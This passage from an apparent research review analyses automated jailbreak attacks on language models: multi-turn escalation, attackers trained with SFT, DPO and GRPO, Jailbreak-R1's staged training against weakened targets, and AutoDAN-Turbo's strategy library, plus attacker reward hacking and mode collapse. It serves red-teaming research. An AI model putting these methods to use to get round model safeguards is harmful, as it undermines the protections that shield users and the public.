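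### The argument that conversation weakens refusals

Zhang and colleagues set out the reasoning behind multi-turn attacks most fully. It has four steps.

1. A chat model interprets each prompt in the light of the whole conversation.
2. An attacker can therefore spread a harmful request over several prompts that each look harmless.
3. Many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit and sits in a single prompt.
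4. Early turns make refusal less likely, because by the time the request becomes explicit the target may have accepted a framing or already written part of the answer.

Remembering the conversation can help the target resist an attack. In the R³ experiments, the attack did worse when the target's earlier refusals stayed in its input.

Spreading a request over several turns hides the intent in the prompts, but a filter can still catch a harmful answer. Guo and colleagues tested this in the DialTree paper by adding filters for both prompts and replies. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, one filter lowered DialTree's success rate only from 81.5% to 76.5%, but it lowered the rate of an earlier version, which had only the supervised stage of training, from 51% to 20%. Both versions hold conversations, so conversation alone can't explain how DialTree got past the filter. With a different filter on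 Gemma-2-9B, both versions lost about a quarter of their successes.

The claim about safety mechanisms describes current practice, which developers can change. Guo and colleagues say in the MTSA paper that safety training has focused on single exchanges. They instead trained a target on whole conversations, and report that it became safer in both single-round and multi-round tests without refusing more harmless requests.

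The remaining claim is that early turns lower the target's resistance to later ones. The usual evidence for this is success rates by turn.

### Success by turn and by length of conversation

Guo and colleagues measured how often, at each turn, DialTree's target gave a reply with the top harmfulness score. The share rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then levelled off.

Each point on this curve most likely gives the share of all conversations with a harmful reply at that turn, including conversations that had already produced one. The curve doesn't seem to be cumulative, with each point counting all successes up to that turn. The description refers to harmful replies "at each turn", and a cumulative curve should end at the attack's overall success rate, which is 81.5% in the main results, well above the 60% where this curve ends. The curve also can't show the success rate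 among only the conversations that hadn't yet succeeded, because rates that climb from 26% to 60% and stay there for a fifth turn would give an overall success rate above 90%.

On that reading, an attacker sending unrelated prompts of equal quality would produce a flat line at 26.1%, so something about the conversation must explain the rise. The target's resistance may have weakened, but DialTree's attacker also reads the replies, so its later prompts may be better. One of its strategies is to open with a mild question and escalate, in which case the first turn isn't a serious attempt. A target that has complied once may also keep complying, which would raise the later points without the attacker succeeding on any new goals.

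Guo and colleagues also varied the number of turns in the dialogue tree. Success rose on all three targets as conversations lengthened from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. They suspect the drop comes from training, because a single reward at the end of a long conversation gives the attacker little information about which turn helped. If so, the drop isn't evidence that targets become harder to jailbreak after five turns.

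SEMA-Auto's results suggest that most of the benefit comes in the first few turns. Its successful conversations took a median of two turns. On HarmBench, it drew a harmful reply for 86.2% of goals within three turns, and extending the limit to ten raised this only to 88.8%. The same extension raised the scripted SEMA's rate from 75.3% to 83.8%. Conversations were longer with harder targets. On AdvBench and HarmBench combined, SEMA-Auto averaged 2.7 turns per conversation with Qwen2.5-3B, 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6.3 with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

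Continuing an attack after it succeeds can undo the success. GOAT cannot stop early, so it always uses all ten turns. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, it got a harmful reply at some point on 66.7% of HarmBench goals, but the target's last reply was harmful on only 5.0%. Feng and colleagues warn that extra turns may push a target back towards refusal. The conversation may also drift to a subject where the answer no longer counts as a success.

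### Whether extra turns are only extra tries

Every turn gives the attacker another chance to succeed, so the same number of unrelated prompts, each sent in a new conversation, might succeed just as often. If they did, the target's memory of the conversation would contribute nothing to the attack's success.

If DialTree's curve were cumulative, arithmetic would seem to support this objection. Four independent tries, each with a 26.1% chance of success, would have a 70% chance of at least one success (1 − (1 − 0.261)⁴). The conversation reached only 60% by its fourth turn, so it would look worse than four fresh starts.

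The 70% figure assumes that every goal is equally hard. If half of the goals instead succeed 50% of the time and the other half 2.2% of the time, the average is still 26.1%, but four tries succeed on 94% of the easy goals and 9% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. Retries add less here because the easy goals have usually succeeded by the second try, and retries rarely help with the hard ones. In the extreme case, 26.1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, so four tries still give 26.1%. Four tries could therefore give anything from 26% to 70%, and a cumulative 60% might be better or worse than the result of repeated tries.

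The next table shows how large this effect is. It compares the success rates that Guo and colleagues and Feng and colleagues measured when attacks were retried with the rates expected if all goals were equally hard.

| Attack | ASR@1 | Attempts | Expected if goals were equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack, four targets | 22.6% | 5 | 72% | 45.1% |
| X-Teaming, four targets | 44.9% | 5 | 95% | 78.9% |
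| SEMA-Auto, GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% | 10 | 99% | 74.2% |

ActorAttack is the best guide because its success rate starts near 26.1%. It reached 38.5% after three attempts and 45.1% after five, so four would give a little over 40%. If repeated single prompts improved at the same rate, even a cumulative success rate of 60% would be higher than theirs. The comparison is rough because each ActorAttack attempt is a conversation, not a single prompt.

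A direct test would use one attacker, one set of goals and a fixed number of queries, and would clear the target's memory between prompts in half of the runs. Zhang and colleagues did part of this when they held turns, retries and total queries fixed for five attacks. Some of the attacks lost much of their advantage, and the ranking changed substantially. They conclude that a success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do. They also found that sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could work about as well as more elaborate methods of inventing new ones, which suggests that much of the attacks' success comes from repetition. However, all five attacks are multi-turn, so the experiment doesn't compare conversations with repeated single prompts.

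The comparison between DialTree and Jailbreak-R1 is cruder. Both train their attackers with SFT and GRPO, but Jailbreak-R1 sends single prompts to a target without memory. Across ten targets, DialTree used 2.8 queries on average and succeeded on 85% of goals, while Jailbreak-R1 used 4.8 queries and succeeded on 18%. This favours conversation, but the gap is too large to credit to the target's memory alone. DialTree's attacker also reads the target's replies and learned from a tree of alternatives. The query counts and success rates may also not describe the same attempts, because ASR@1 allows one attempt and Jailbreak-R1 needs only one query per attempt.

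The best evidence for the objection comes from an experiment that Feng and colleagues ran for another purpose. They trained five versions of SEMA-Auto that differed only in how harmful a reply had to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the attacker to stop. The attacker learned to finish in 1.02 turns on average with the threshold at 0.7, and in 2.47 turns with it at 0.95. Yet all five versions ended with validation rewards between 0.919 and 0.937. A trained attacker could evidently do about as well with one prompt as with a short conversation, at least by the measure it was trained on. But the target in this training was Llama-3.1-8B, which is much easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.4 or GPT-6 Astra. A single prompt may not be enough against those models.

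## Whether the attacker model is trained

An attacker counts as trained if preparing it to attack changes its weights and the change persists from one goal to the next. One can test this by deleting any text the attacker has stored, giving it a new goal and comparing its prompts with those of the model its developers started from. Only a trained attacker's prompts will still differ.

PAIR's attacker doesn't count as trained, because Chao and colleagues used an already trained language model and didn't change its weights. AutoDAN-Turbo's doesn't count either, because everything it learns is stored in its strategy library. GCG is harder to classify because it uses gradients, as training does, and the string that Zou and colleagues built on 25 goals also worked on new ones. But GCG uses the gradients to change the input text, not the weights, so the DialTree table's "none" is correct.

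*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which only one part is trained. A small neural network learns to choose how to alter the prompt, and a language model with fixed weights then rewrites it. The attack as a whole still meets the definition.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO

An attacker with weights θ writes output y given input x with probability π_θ(y | x). The input is the goal in Jailbreak-R1, and the goal and the conversation so far in MTSA.

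SFT gives the attacker example outputs to imitate. For an example y*, it minimises

L(θ) = −log π_θ(y* | x)

The SFT loss has the same form as GCG's, but SFT lowers it by changing the attacker's weights instead of the input. The loss doesn't depend on whether an example works against a target, so the attacker imitates weak examples as closely as strong ones and can't learn from failures.

DPO uses pairs. For the same input x, it takes a better output y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ and minimises

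L(θ) = −log σ(β [log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the attacker from before the update, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the expression in square brackets is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better output and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1. DPO uses only the order of the two outputs and ignores how much better one is than the other.

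GRPO needs neither examples nor pairs. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one goal, and each prompt i earns a reward rᵢ. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how each prompt did compared with its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

In this formula r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. GRPO then raises the probability of the tokens in prompts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. For each token, it maximises

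min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

The ratio ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the update. The clip function limits how much the attacker can gain by changing one token's probability in a single update. D is a penalty that grows as the attacker moves away from a reference model.

### One GRPO group worked by hand

Suppose the attacker in the codeword example writes four prompts. Each prompt scores 1 if the reply contains the codeword and 0 if it doesn't.

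| Prompt | Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the codeword outright | A refusal | 0 | −0.58 |
| Asks for a hint | "It's a fruit" | 0 | −0.58 |
| Guesses that it is a fruit and asks which one | Contains "quince" | 1 | +1.73 |
| Asks about the weather | A weather forecast | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful prompt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failed prompt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The request for a hint gets the same penalty as the question about the weather, although it came much closer to succeeding.

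If the update makes one token in the successful prompt 1.3 times as likely as before, then with ε = 0.2 the token's term in the objective is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, not 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25. Making the token even more likely in this update would not increase the objective.

If all four prompts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This is a serious problem when successes are rare. If one prompt in a hundred works, a group of six independent prompts contains no success 94% of the time.

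In three GRPO runs against a small open model, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) recorded a rise in the share of the attacker's prompts that succeeded, from about 4% at the start of training to 40% at the end. The share of groups that gave the attacker something to learn from rose from 39% to 89%. An attacker that starts with no successes would never begin to improve this way.

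### Jailbreak-R1's three stages

Jailbreak-R1 starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Guo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone would do badly with such a model, because it has too little knowledge of jailbreaks to produce many that work and tends to repeat any that do. They therefore train it in three stages.

1. **Imitation.** SFT teaches the model to write a plan followed by a prompt, using about 2,000 examples.
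2. **Exploration.** GRPO rewards consistency and diversity, and the target plays no part. A classifier checks whether the prompt still pursues the goal. If it doesn't, the reward is 0. If it does, the reward is 1 plus a bonus of 0 to 1, which is higher the less the prompt resembles the others in its group.
3. **Success.** GRPO now sends each prompt to a target. A failure earns 0, and a success earns 1 plus the diversity bonus. Guo and colleagues use three copies of the target with deliberately weakened safety training, starting with the weakest.

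The order matters because each stage makes useful rewards more common in the next. Imitation gives the attacker some prompts that might work. Exploration can reward any prompt that stays on topic, so the attacker gets feedback even if it can't yet jailbreak anything. The attacker then trains against the weakest copy of the target, where attacks succeed often enough for groups to contain both successes and failures, and moves to stronger copies as it improves. All three copies are weakened, so in the standard setup the attacker never trains against an intact target.

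The diversity bonus also lets the attacker learn from groups in which every prompt succeeds. With a reward for success alone, every advantage in such a group would be zero. If four prompts succeed with bonuses of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, their rewards run from 1 to 2 and their advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. GRPO then makes the most repetitive prompt less likely, even though it worked.

Guo and colleagues chose GRPO over PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards. They argue that PPO learns inefficiently from sparse rewards, and that its token-by-token estimates don't capture diversity well because diversity is a property of whole prompts.

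### Jailbreak-R1's results and ablations

The next table gives the averages Guo and colleagues report for eight targets from 2025 or earlier, using HarmBench goals. The diversity column is the plain average of their scores for those targets.

| Attack | ASR | Diversity | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 42% | 0.75 | 2.34 |
| TAP | 46% | 0.78 | 2.42 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 52% | 0.92 | 2.60 |
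| Jailbreak-R1 without imitation | 56% | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 65% | 0.98 | 2.05 |

Leaving out the imitation stage lowers the success rate by about nine points and reduces diversity considerably. The version without imitation still succeeds more often than the untrained attacks and needs the fewest attempts. Its attacker may have settled on a few prompts that work quickly when they work at all, which would fit Guo and colleagues' explanation that it converges on a local optimum.

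The diversity scores are somewhat suspect because Guo and colleagues measure diversity by how much the prompts differ in wording and meaning, and during training they reward the attacker for those same differences. A high score shows that the training achieved what it rewarded, but it doesn't show whether the prompts also use different strategies.

In other ablations, the exploration stage reduced the number of attempts per success but did little for the success rate, and an attacker that skipped it produced slightly less diverse attacks. Success training tended to raise success and lower diversity, despite the bonus. The reward rose steadily when Guo and colleagues trained against the weakened copies, but not when they trained against an intact target from the start. This supports their account of sparse rewards, but the comparison only covers rewards during training, which are easier to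 earn from a weakened target, so it doesn't show how much the final success rate depends on the weakened copies.

Guo and colleagues also found that planning before writing a prompt didn't improve the base model's attacks but helped a lot after imitation training. The model apparently has to learn what a useful plan looks like.

Guo and colleagues list as a limitation that Jailbreak-R1 can't improve a prompt after reading the target's reply. It uses extra queries mainly by writing more prompts, so those prompts must be diverse. When they allowed 20 queries per goal, Jailbreak-R1's success rate kept rising, while the other methods gained less from the extra queries.

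On GPT-4o, Jailbreak-R1 scored 62% in its own paper but 27% in the DialTree tests by Guo and colleagues, who used a stricter judge and allowed only one attempt.

### How MTSA trains its attacker

MTSA's attacker has to learn to ask questions that prepare later ones, which is harder than learning to write a good prompt. An early question may get a harmless reply and still help the attack succeed later, so a reward based only on the immediate reply would undervalue it.

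MTSA trains its attacker to plan. Before each prompt, the attacker writes an assessment of the conversation so far and a plan for what to do next. The target never receives this text. Guo and colleagues teach Zephyr-7B-beta to do this through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a small set of synthetic conversations.

The other is how it forms pairs for DPO. Both prompts in a pair come at the same point in the same conversation. The attacker and target then continue from each prompt to the end, and the prompt whose conversation ends with the higher reward counts as the better one. The reward combines a safety classifier's estimate that the reply is unsafe with a bonus for diversity.

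In the codeword example, suppose the attacker is choosing its second question. If it asks for the codeword's first letter, the target answers "Q" but then refuses all further questions. If it asks what the target likes to cook, it learns nothing immediately, but three turns later the target mentions quince jam. MTSA would favour the cooking question, whereas a reward based on the next reply would favour the letter question.

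Scoring a prompt by how the conversation ends is noisy, because the ending also depends on every later prompt and reply. A good prompt can score badly because of a bad one two turns later. MTSA samples only a few alternatives at each point and keeps the best and the worst, so which ones it keeps depends heavily on chance.

Guo and colleagues repeat this process for three rounds. In each round, the attacker exchanges messages with the current target, and the researchers then use DPO to update the attacker and a separate method to train the target to resist. The attacker therefore has to find new weaknesses as old ones disappear. After each round, they test the attacker on 200 AdvBench goals, with the original models as targets, and report the results in percent.

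| Target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 72.0 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude-3.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 56.0 | +1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 | +4.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 51.0 | 58.5 | 64.0 | +13.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 67.0 | 71.0 | 74.5 | +7.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 61.1 | 63.9 | +5.8 |

The average rises by about three points a round, but the gain is uneven. On GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 it is three more goals out of 200, which could easily be chance. The attacker was trained against Zephyr and Llama-2 but improved most on Vicuna, so at least some of what it learned carried over to another open model. The published results start after the first round and don't include the attacker with SFT alone, so we can't separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO.

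To test the planning step, Guo and colleagues removed the plans from the training data and retrained the attacker. The retrained attacker drew clearly less toxic replies than the full version. They chart only toxicity, not success rates, so the size of the effect on ASR is unknown. An attacker without plans also generates less text before each prompt, so part of the benefit of planning could come from the extra computation rather than the content of the plans.

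The attacker also seems limited by the length of its training conversations, which had at most five turns. In a longer test, the toxicity score of the target's replies peaked at 3.49 in the third turn and fell to 2.15 by the eighth. Guo and colleagues explain that their strategy is meant to produce effective attacks in the first few turns, and that the attacker can't plan well over longer conversations.

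### What training is worth

Most comparisons between trained and untrained attackers also change the method, but Tava's experiment compares the same attacker before and after training. He tested Qwen2.5-14B on 26 goals held out of its training, with an unmodified Phi-4-mini as the target. Over three runs, ASR@1 rose from 0–4% to 58–81%. ASR@8 rose from about 20% to 100%.

Training made a large difference here, but from a low baseline. Tava gave the attacker no descriptions of strategies, whereas PAIR's instructions include some. The target is also a small model that the attacker had practised against at the start of training.

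The case for training the attacker is weaker when multi-turn attacks are compared with each other. In the DialTree tests, MTSA's success rate averaged 25.1% on the closed models and 37.9% on the open ones. X-Teaming, which involves no attacker training, did better on both, with 29.3% and 45.2%. ActorAttack, also untrained, did worse, with 23.6% and 20.6%. A well-organised group of untrained models can evidently outperform one small model trained with DPO, at least as MTSA trains it.

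Training makes it practical to use a small attacker. MTSA and Jailbreak-R1 both use models with about seven billion parameters. When Guo and colleagues built MTSA's attacker on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of Zephyr, which they consider less capable, its prompts became more diverse but hardly more effective. They conclude that jailbreaking requires little beyond the ability to follow instructions and some creativity. They compared two models of similar size, so the result is little evidence of what a much larger attacker could do.

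Training also reduces the number of queries needed during the attack, since Jailbreak-R1 can try a goal with a single prompt. However, the training itself requires many queries. Each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 training prompts, equal to the queries in about 410 full PAIR attempts. Training makes sense for someone who will test many goals, particularly if the training target is an open model that they can run themselves.

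Training the attacker is useful only if its attacks transfer to other models, and the evidence on this is mixed. DialTree trained its attacker only against the very small Llama-3.2-1B, yet averaged 82.7% success on six closed models. SEMA-Auto's attacker, trained on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, transferred poorly to newer targets. In the Jailbreak-R1 paper, extra training against Llama-2-7B raised success on that model by 3.8% but lowered it on Llama3-8B by 4.3%. Models share some weaknesses, but an attacker that specialises in one target may become worse at exploiting others.

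### Collapse onto a few prompts

An attacker trained on the usual objective, maximising expected reward, gains nothing by varying its prompts. If three different prompts succeed 90%, 89% and 88% of the time, its best policy is to write the 90% prompt every time, which researchers call mode collapse. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes this problem and an alternative, which is to train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. It would then use each of the three about a third of the time.

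Collapse matters more in safety testing than in most uses of reinforcement learning, because a developer who wants to fix weaknesses needs to find many of them. An attacker can have an excellent success rate while repeatedly finding the same weakness.

Tava measured how similar in meaning the prompts written for the same goal became, using distances between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). After 24 updates, the average distance was 37% to 39% smaller than before training in all three runs. The prompts had also grown longer, and longer prompts tend to have closer embeddings. When he compared prompts of similar length, the drop was 28% to 32%, though with wider margins of error.

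Across the pooled runs, a single family of strategies grew from 14% of successful prompts early in training to 63% at the end. The collapse in diversity was far from total, since only 13% to 21% of prompt pairs were near duplicates and the successes in one run remained spread over four families. In two of the runs, diversity rose at first. Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results, so the figures may be somewhat too favourable to his hypothesis.

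A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested whether the changing target caused the narrowing. In the original runs the target also learned to refuse successful attacks, which might have left the attacker with fewer options. Tava repeated the training with a target that never changed. After 12 updates, the attacker kept only 50% of its original diversity, compared with 89% when the target was learning too. A learning target therefore seems to delay the narrowing. Prompts that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so an attacker that follows the reward will keep moving towards prompts similar to its earlier successes. Tava had only one run for each condition and doesn't claim to have proved the cause.

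This result gives some support to MTSA's practice of updating the attacker and target in turn. Similarly, *Active Attacks* (2025) changes the target during training so that the attacker stops earning rewards for weaknesses it has already found. This reportedly adds 6% to training time.

Rewarding diversity directly, as Jailbreak-R1 does, does not always work well. *PIPETTE* (2026) examines attackers trained for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. These attackers could satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward sometimes produced an attacker that was more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tests, but it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed. Without that reward, the best of the trained attackers produced successful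 prompts that were slightly less varied than those of the untrained Qwen3-8B model.

### Exploiting the reward and inheriting the data

A trained attacker learns whatever earns rewards, which may not be what its developers wanted. In the codeword example, the judge only checks whether the codeword appears in the reply. An attacker could learn to ask for a long list of fruits that would include the codeword, "quince". The judge would record a success even though the target hadn't revealed anything. This is called reward hacking, and it is more dangerous for a trained attacker than for PAIR, because a false success ends one PAIR run, but in training it makes the attacker more likely to write similar prompts for every later goal.

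The type of reward appears to matter. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that early trials, in which an attacker trained on a single goal with rewards from an automatic detector, produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking. When the attacker trained on many goals with language models as judges, the researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking.

Using a separate judge for the final test helps to expose the problem. MTSA's attacker gets its reward from a safety classifier, while GPT-4o assesses the harm in the final results. Tava used one classifier for both, with no human check. He acknowledges that the classifier's preferences may have contributed to the shift towards one family of strategies. His success rates depend on the classifier much more than his diversity findings do.

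Guo and colleagues write that MTSA's conversations also rely on manual templates, which limits the attacker to the coverage and quality of its initial dataset. More starting data didn't necessarily help. They tried sets of 50 to 400 conversations chosen for variety, and the set of 100 gave the best combination of diversity and toxicity after a round of training.

Their claim about the dataset is probably too strong for reinforcement learning in general. Tava's attacker had no examples to imitate and still learned to succeed on most goals. In the DialTree paper, Guo and colleagues describe strategies their attacker used that were absent from its SFT data. Starting data seems to affect which strategies an attacker finds first and how quickly, but not to set a firm limit on what it can find.

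### Which design choices matter

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the parts of a reinforcement-learning attack one at a time. Their trained network chooses among five ways of rewriting a prompt, such as making it longer or rephrasing it. A helper model rewrites the prompt in the chosen way, the target replies, and the network receives a reward based on how closely the reply resembles a reference answer from a model without safety training. The targets were four open models with one to four billion parameters.

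They compared a graded reward, which rises with the resemblance, and a pass-or-fail reward, which is given only if the resemblance exceeds a threshold. The table gives the success rate for each reward in percent.

| Target | Request alone | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0 | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3 | 63.1 | 46.4 |
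| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8 | 59.2 | 49.4 |

In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' experiments, graded rewards did not consistently outperform pass-or-fail rewards, although their abstract names graded rewards and long episodes (runs with more rewriting steps) as the main drivers of success. The graded reward did better on the two Llama models, but by about four points and with overlapping confidence intervals. The pass-or-fail reward did better on the other two models by 10 and 17 points, with no overlap between the intervals.

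Graded rewards had a clearer advantage when the researchers added safety filters before and after the target, and did better in every combination. This fits the reasoning behind Jailbreak-R1's weakened targets, that the attacker needs some other signal to learn from when successes are rare. A graded reward may only misdirect training when successes are common, because a reply can resemble the reference answer without being a successful jailbreak. How often a target refuses plain requests doesn't reliably predict how common successes will be. Qwen3-4B answered fewer plain requests than Llama-3.2-3B but was much easier to attack once the attacker had been trained.

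Longer episodes helped against the Llama models, but episodes of only five steps worked best against Qwen, and episode length made almost no difference against Tiny-aya.

Other choices gave more uniform results:

- Doubling the number of rewriting options from five to ten made the attack worse, probably because the network had more to explore with the same amount of training.
- Training on 20 harmful questions worked better than training on 5, but also better than training on all 520.
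- A bonus for reaching a high similarity score brought no improvement.
- PPO and DDQN, a different type of learning algorithm that estimates the value of each option, performed about equally well.

The result for 520 questions is the most surprising, since more varied training data usually helps a model generalise. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the full set may be too complex for the network to find stable patterns. That is plausible for such a small network with only five options, but it may not apply to MTSA or Jailbreak-R1, which adjust an entire language model.

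The success measure also weakens these comparisons. A reply counts as a success if it is similar enough to the reference answer and contains no refusal words. The researchers avoided language-model judges because they are unreliable on adversarial prompts, but they score the attack with the same similarity measure used to reward it in training. They also note that some reference answers may be refusals, which can inflate the success rate.

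## Learning from experience without changing the model's weights

AutoDAN-Turbo gets better at jailbreaking as its strategy library grows, although its attacker's weights never change. This makes it hard to classify in the training column of the DialTree table, which lists it as untrained.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

Besides the attacker and the target, AutoDAN-Turbo needs a scorer (a judge that returns a graded score) and a summariser that turns logged results into strategies. Liu and colleagues build and use the strategy library in five steps.

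1. **Warm-up.** The library is empty and the attacker may try anything it likes on 50 goals, with up to 150 queries for each. AutoDAN-Turbo logs every prompt, reply and score.
2. **Summarising.** It draws two records for the same goal at random from the log. If the second has the higher score, the summariser compares the prompts and describes what the better one did differently. The result is a strategy with a name, a short definition and the better prompt as an example. The summariser also gets a list of the existing strategies, so that it doesn't add the same one twice.
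3. **Filing.** The embedding of the target's reply to the worse prompt becomes the key for finding the strategy again, and the entry also records how much the score rose.
4. **Growth during use.** AutoDAN-Turbo works through the 400 HarmBench goals five times. For each goal it stops at a score of 8.5 or after 150 queries. From the second query on, it retrieves strategies from the library, and when a prompt scores higher than the one before it, the summariser can add a new strategy.
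5. **Testing.** The library is now frozen, and AutoDAN-Turbo goes through the goals once more.

The key is the target's reply to the worse prompt because it represents the situation in which the strategy helped. If a target later gives a similar reply, the same strategy may help again.

The summarising step is the weakest part of the design. Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that raises the score when added to a prompt, but two prompts drawn at random from a log usually differ in many ways. Suppose one is a direct request for the codeword and scores 1, and another is a polite request for a hint and scores 5. These prompts don't show whether the hint or the politeness raised the score, and the procedure doesn't test the summariser's explanation by changing one thing at a time. A wrong explanation may do little harm, because the entry also includes the full example, which the attacker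 can imitate.

### One retrieval in the codeword example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the target has just answered, "I can't tell you the codeword." The library holds five strategies from earlier goals, and AutoDAN-Turbo is set to retrieve two.

| Strategy | Earlier reply that serves as the key | Similarity to the new reply | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I can't share that word." | 0.93 | 1.5 |
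| B | "I'm not able to reveal the password." | 0.88 | 4 |
| C | "That information is private." | 0.81 | 3 |
| D | "I have to keep this to myself." | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| E | "Here is a recipe for jam." | 0.20 | 6 |

AutoDAN-Turbo first selects the four entries with the most similar keys (A, B, C and D), twice as many as it needs. It then sorts these by their rise in score and keeps the top two, B and C. Strategy E had the largest rise, but the first step excludes it because it worked after a very different reply.

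The attacker's instructions depend on how much the retrieved strategies raised the score. If the best one had raised it by more than 5, the attacker would have to use that strategy alone. B and C each raised it by between 2 and 5, so the attacker may combine them. If every strategy had raised it by less than 2, the attacker would be told to avoid them and think of something else.

The attacker receives the goal and the retrieved strategies but not the reply, which affects the next prompt only through this retrieval. The first query for each goal doesn't use the library because there is no reply to search with yet.

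If the next prompt raises the score from 1 to 6, the summariser compares the two prompts and can store the difference as strategy F under the key "I can't tell you the codeword".

### Original results

On GPT-4-1106-turbo, AutoDAN-Turbo had a success rate of 88.5% with Llama-3-70B as both attacker and summariser. It averaged 57.7% across eight targets, all from 2024 or earlier. The runner-up, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight predefined strategies, averaged 33.1%. Even with its library, AutoDAN-Turbo rarely succeeded against the best-defended models of the time. With the smaller Gemma-7B as attacker, its success rate was 3.0% against Claude 2 and 1.6% against Claude 2.1.

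Liu and colleagues tested the frozen library on the same HarmBench goals they had used to extend it, so these scores partly reflect practice on the test questions. To compensate, they gave the rival methods the same total number of iterations. When they ran the library on requests from other datasets, success fell by less than 4%, which suggests that most of its contents aren't specific to the HarmBench goals.

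People can add strategies by hand. Liu and colleagues took seven strategies from academic papers and added them either at the start or after 3,000 iterations without a new discovery. Adding them late worked better, raising the success rate on GPT-4-1106-turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%. They attribute this to the larger number of existing strategies the new ones could combine with.

With Gemma as the attacker, the same insertion appears to add 8.1 points, from 73.8% to 81.9%. But in the paper's main results, Gemma reaches 83.8% on this target without any added strategies. One of the two starting figures is presumably wrong, and if 83.8% is correct, the human strategies made no improvement.

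### Moving the library to other models

Liu and colleagues tested whether strategies transfer between attackers by building a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B as the attacker and then giving it to other attackers. The table compares Gemma's success rates, in percent, using this library and using the library of 73 strategies it built itself.

| Target | Borrowed library, frozen | Borrowed library, updated | Gemma's own library |
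|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.0 | 34.1 | 36.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 34.4 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 42.6 | 43.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.8 | 59.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.8 | 64.4 | 63.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 62.2 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
| Average | 48.9 | 51.1 | 52.5 |

Gemma did almost as well with another model's 21 strategies as with 73 of its own, so later additions to a library seem to help much less than early ones. Changing the attacker had a larger effect. With the same frozen library of 21 strategies, Llama-2-7B averaged 37.5% on these targets and Llama-3-70B averaged 49.7%, so a more capable model evidently makes better use of the same strategies.

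The choice of attacker also limits how much the library can grow. When Liu and colleagues allowed updates, Llama-2-7B added no new strategies to its 21 on any of the seven targets, while the other attackers brought the total to between 23 and 35.

None of these experiments removes only the library, so the value of the first 21 strategies is unknown. The closest test compares methods at equal numbers of queries during the learning stage. On Gemini Pro, AutoDAN-Turbo rose from 19.6% at 10 queries per goal to 66.3% at 125, while PAIR stopped improving at 35.1% after 20. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to continued discovery of strategies. They also report running their models at temperature zero, which makes a model give the same output for the same input. If PAIR's attacker also ran at temperature zero, its extra queries may have been repeats, and its lack of improvement would be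 weak evidence about the value of memory.

### Reusing the library on newer targets

A library can be shared as a file, but in May 2025 the full original was not yet public, so *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) had to build its own with the released code. Even half of the original schedule took more than seven days on a data-centre graphics processor. The discovery of new strategies began to level off within the first 300 rounds, and the paper ended its run there.

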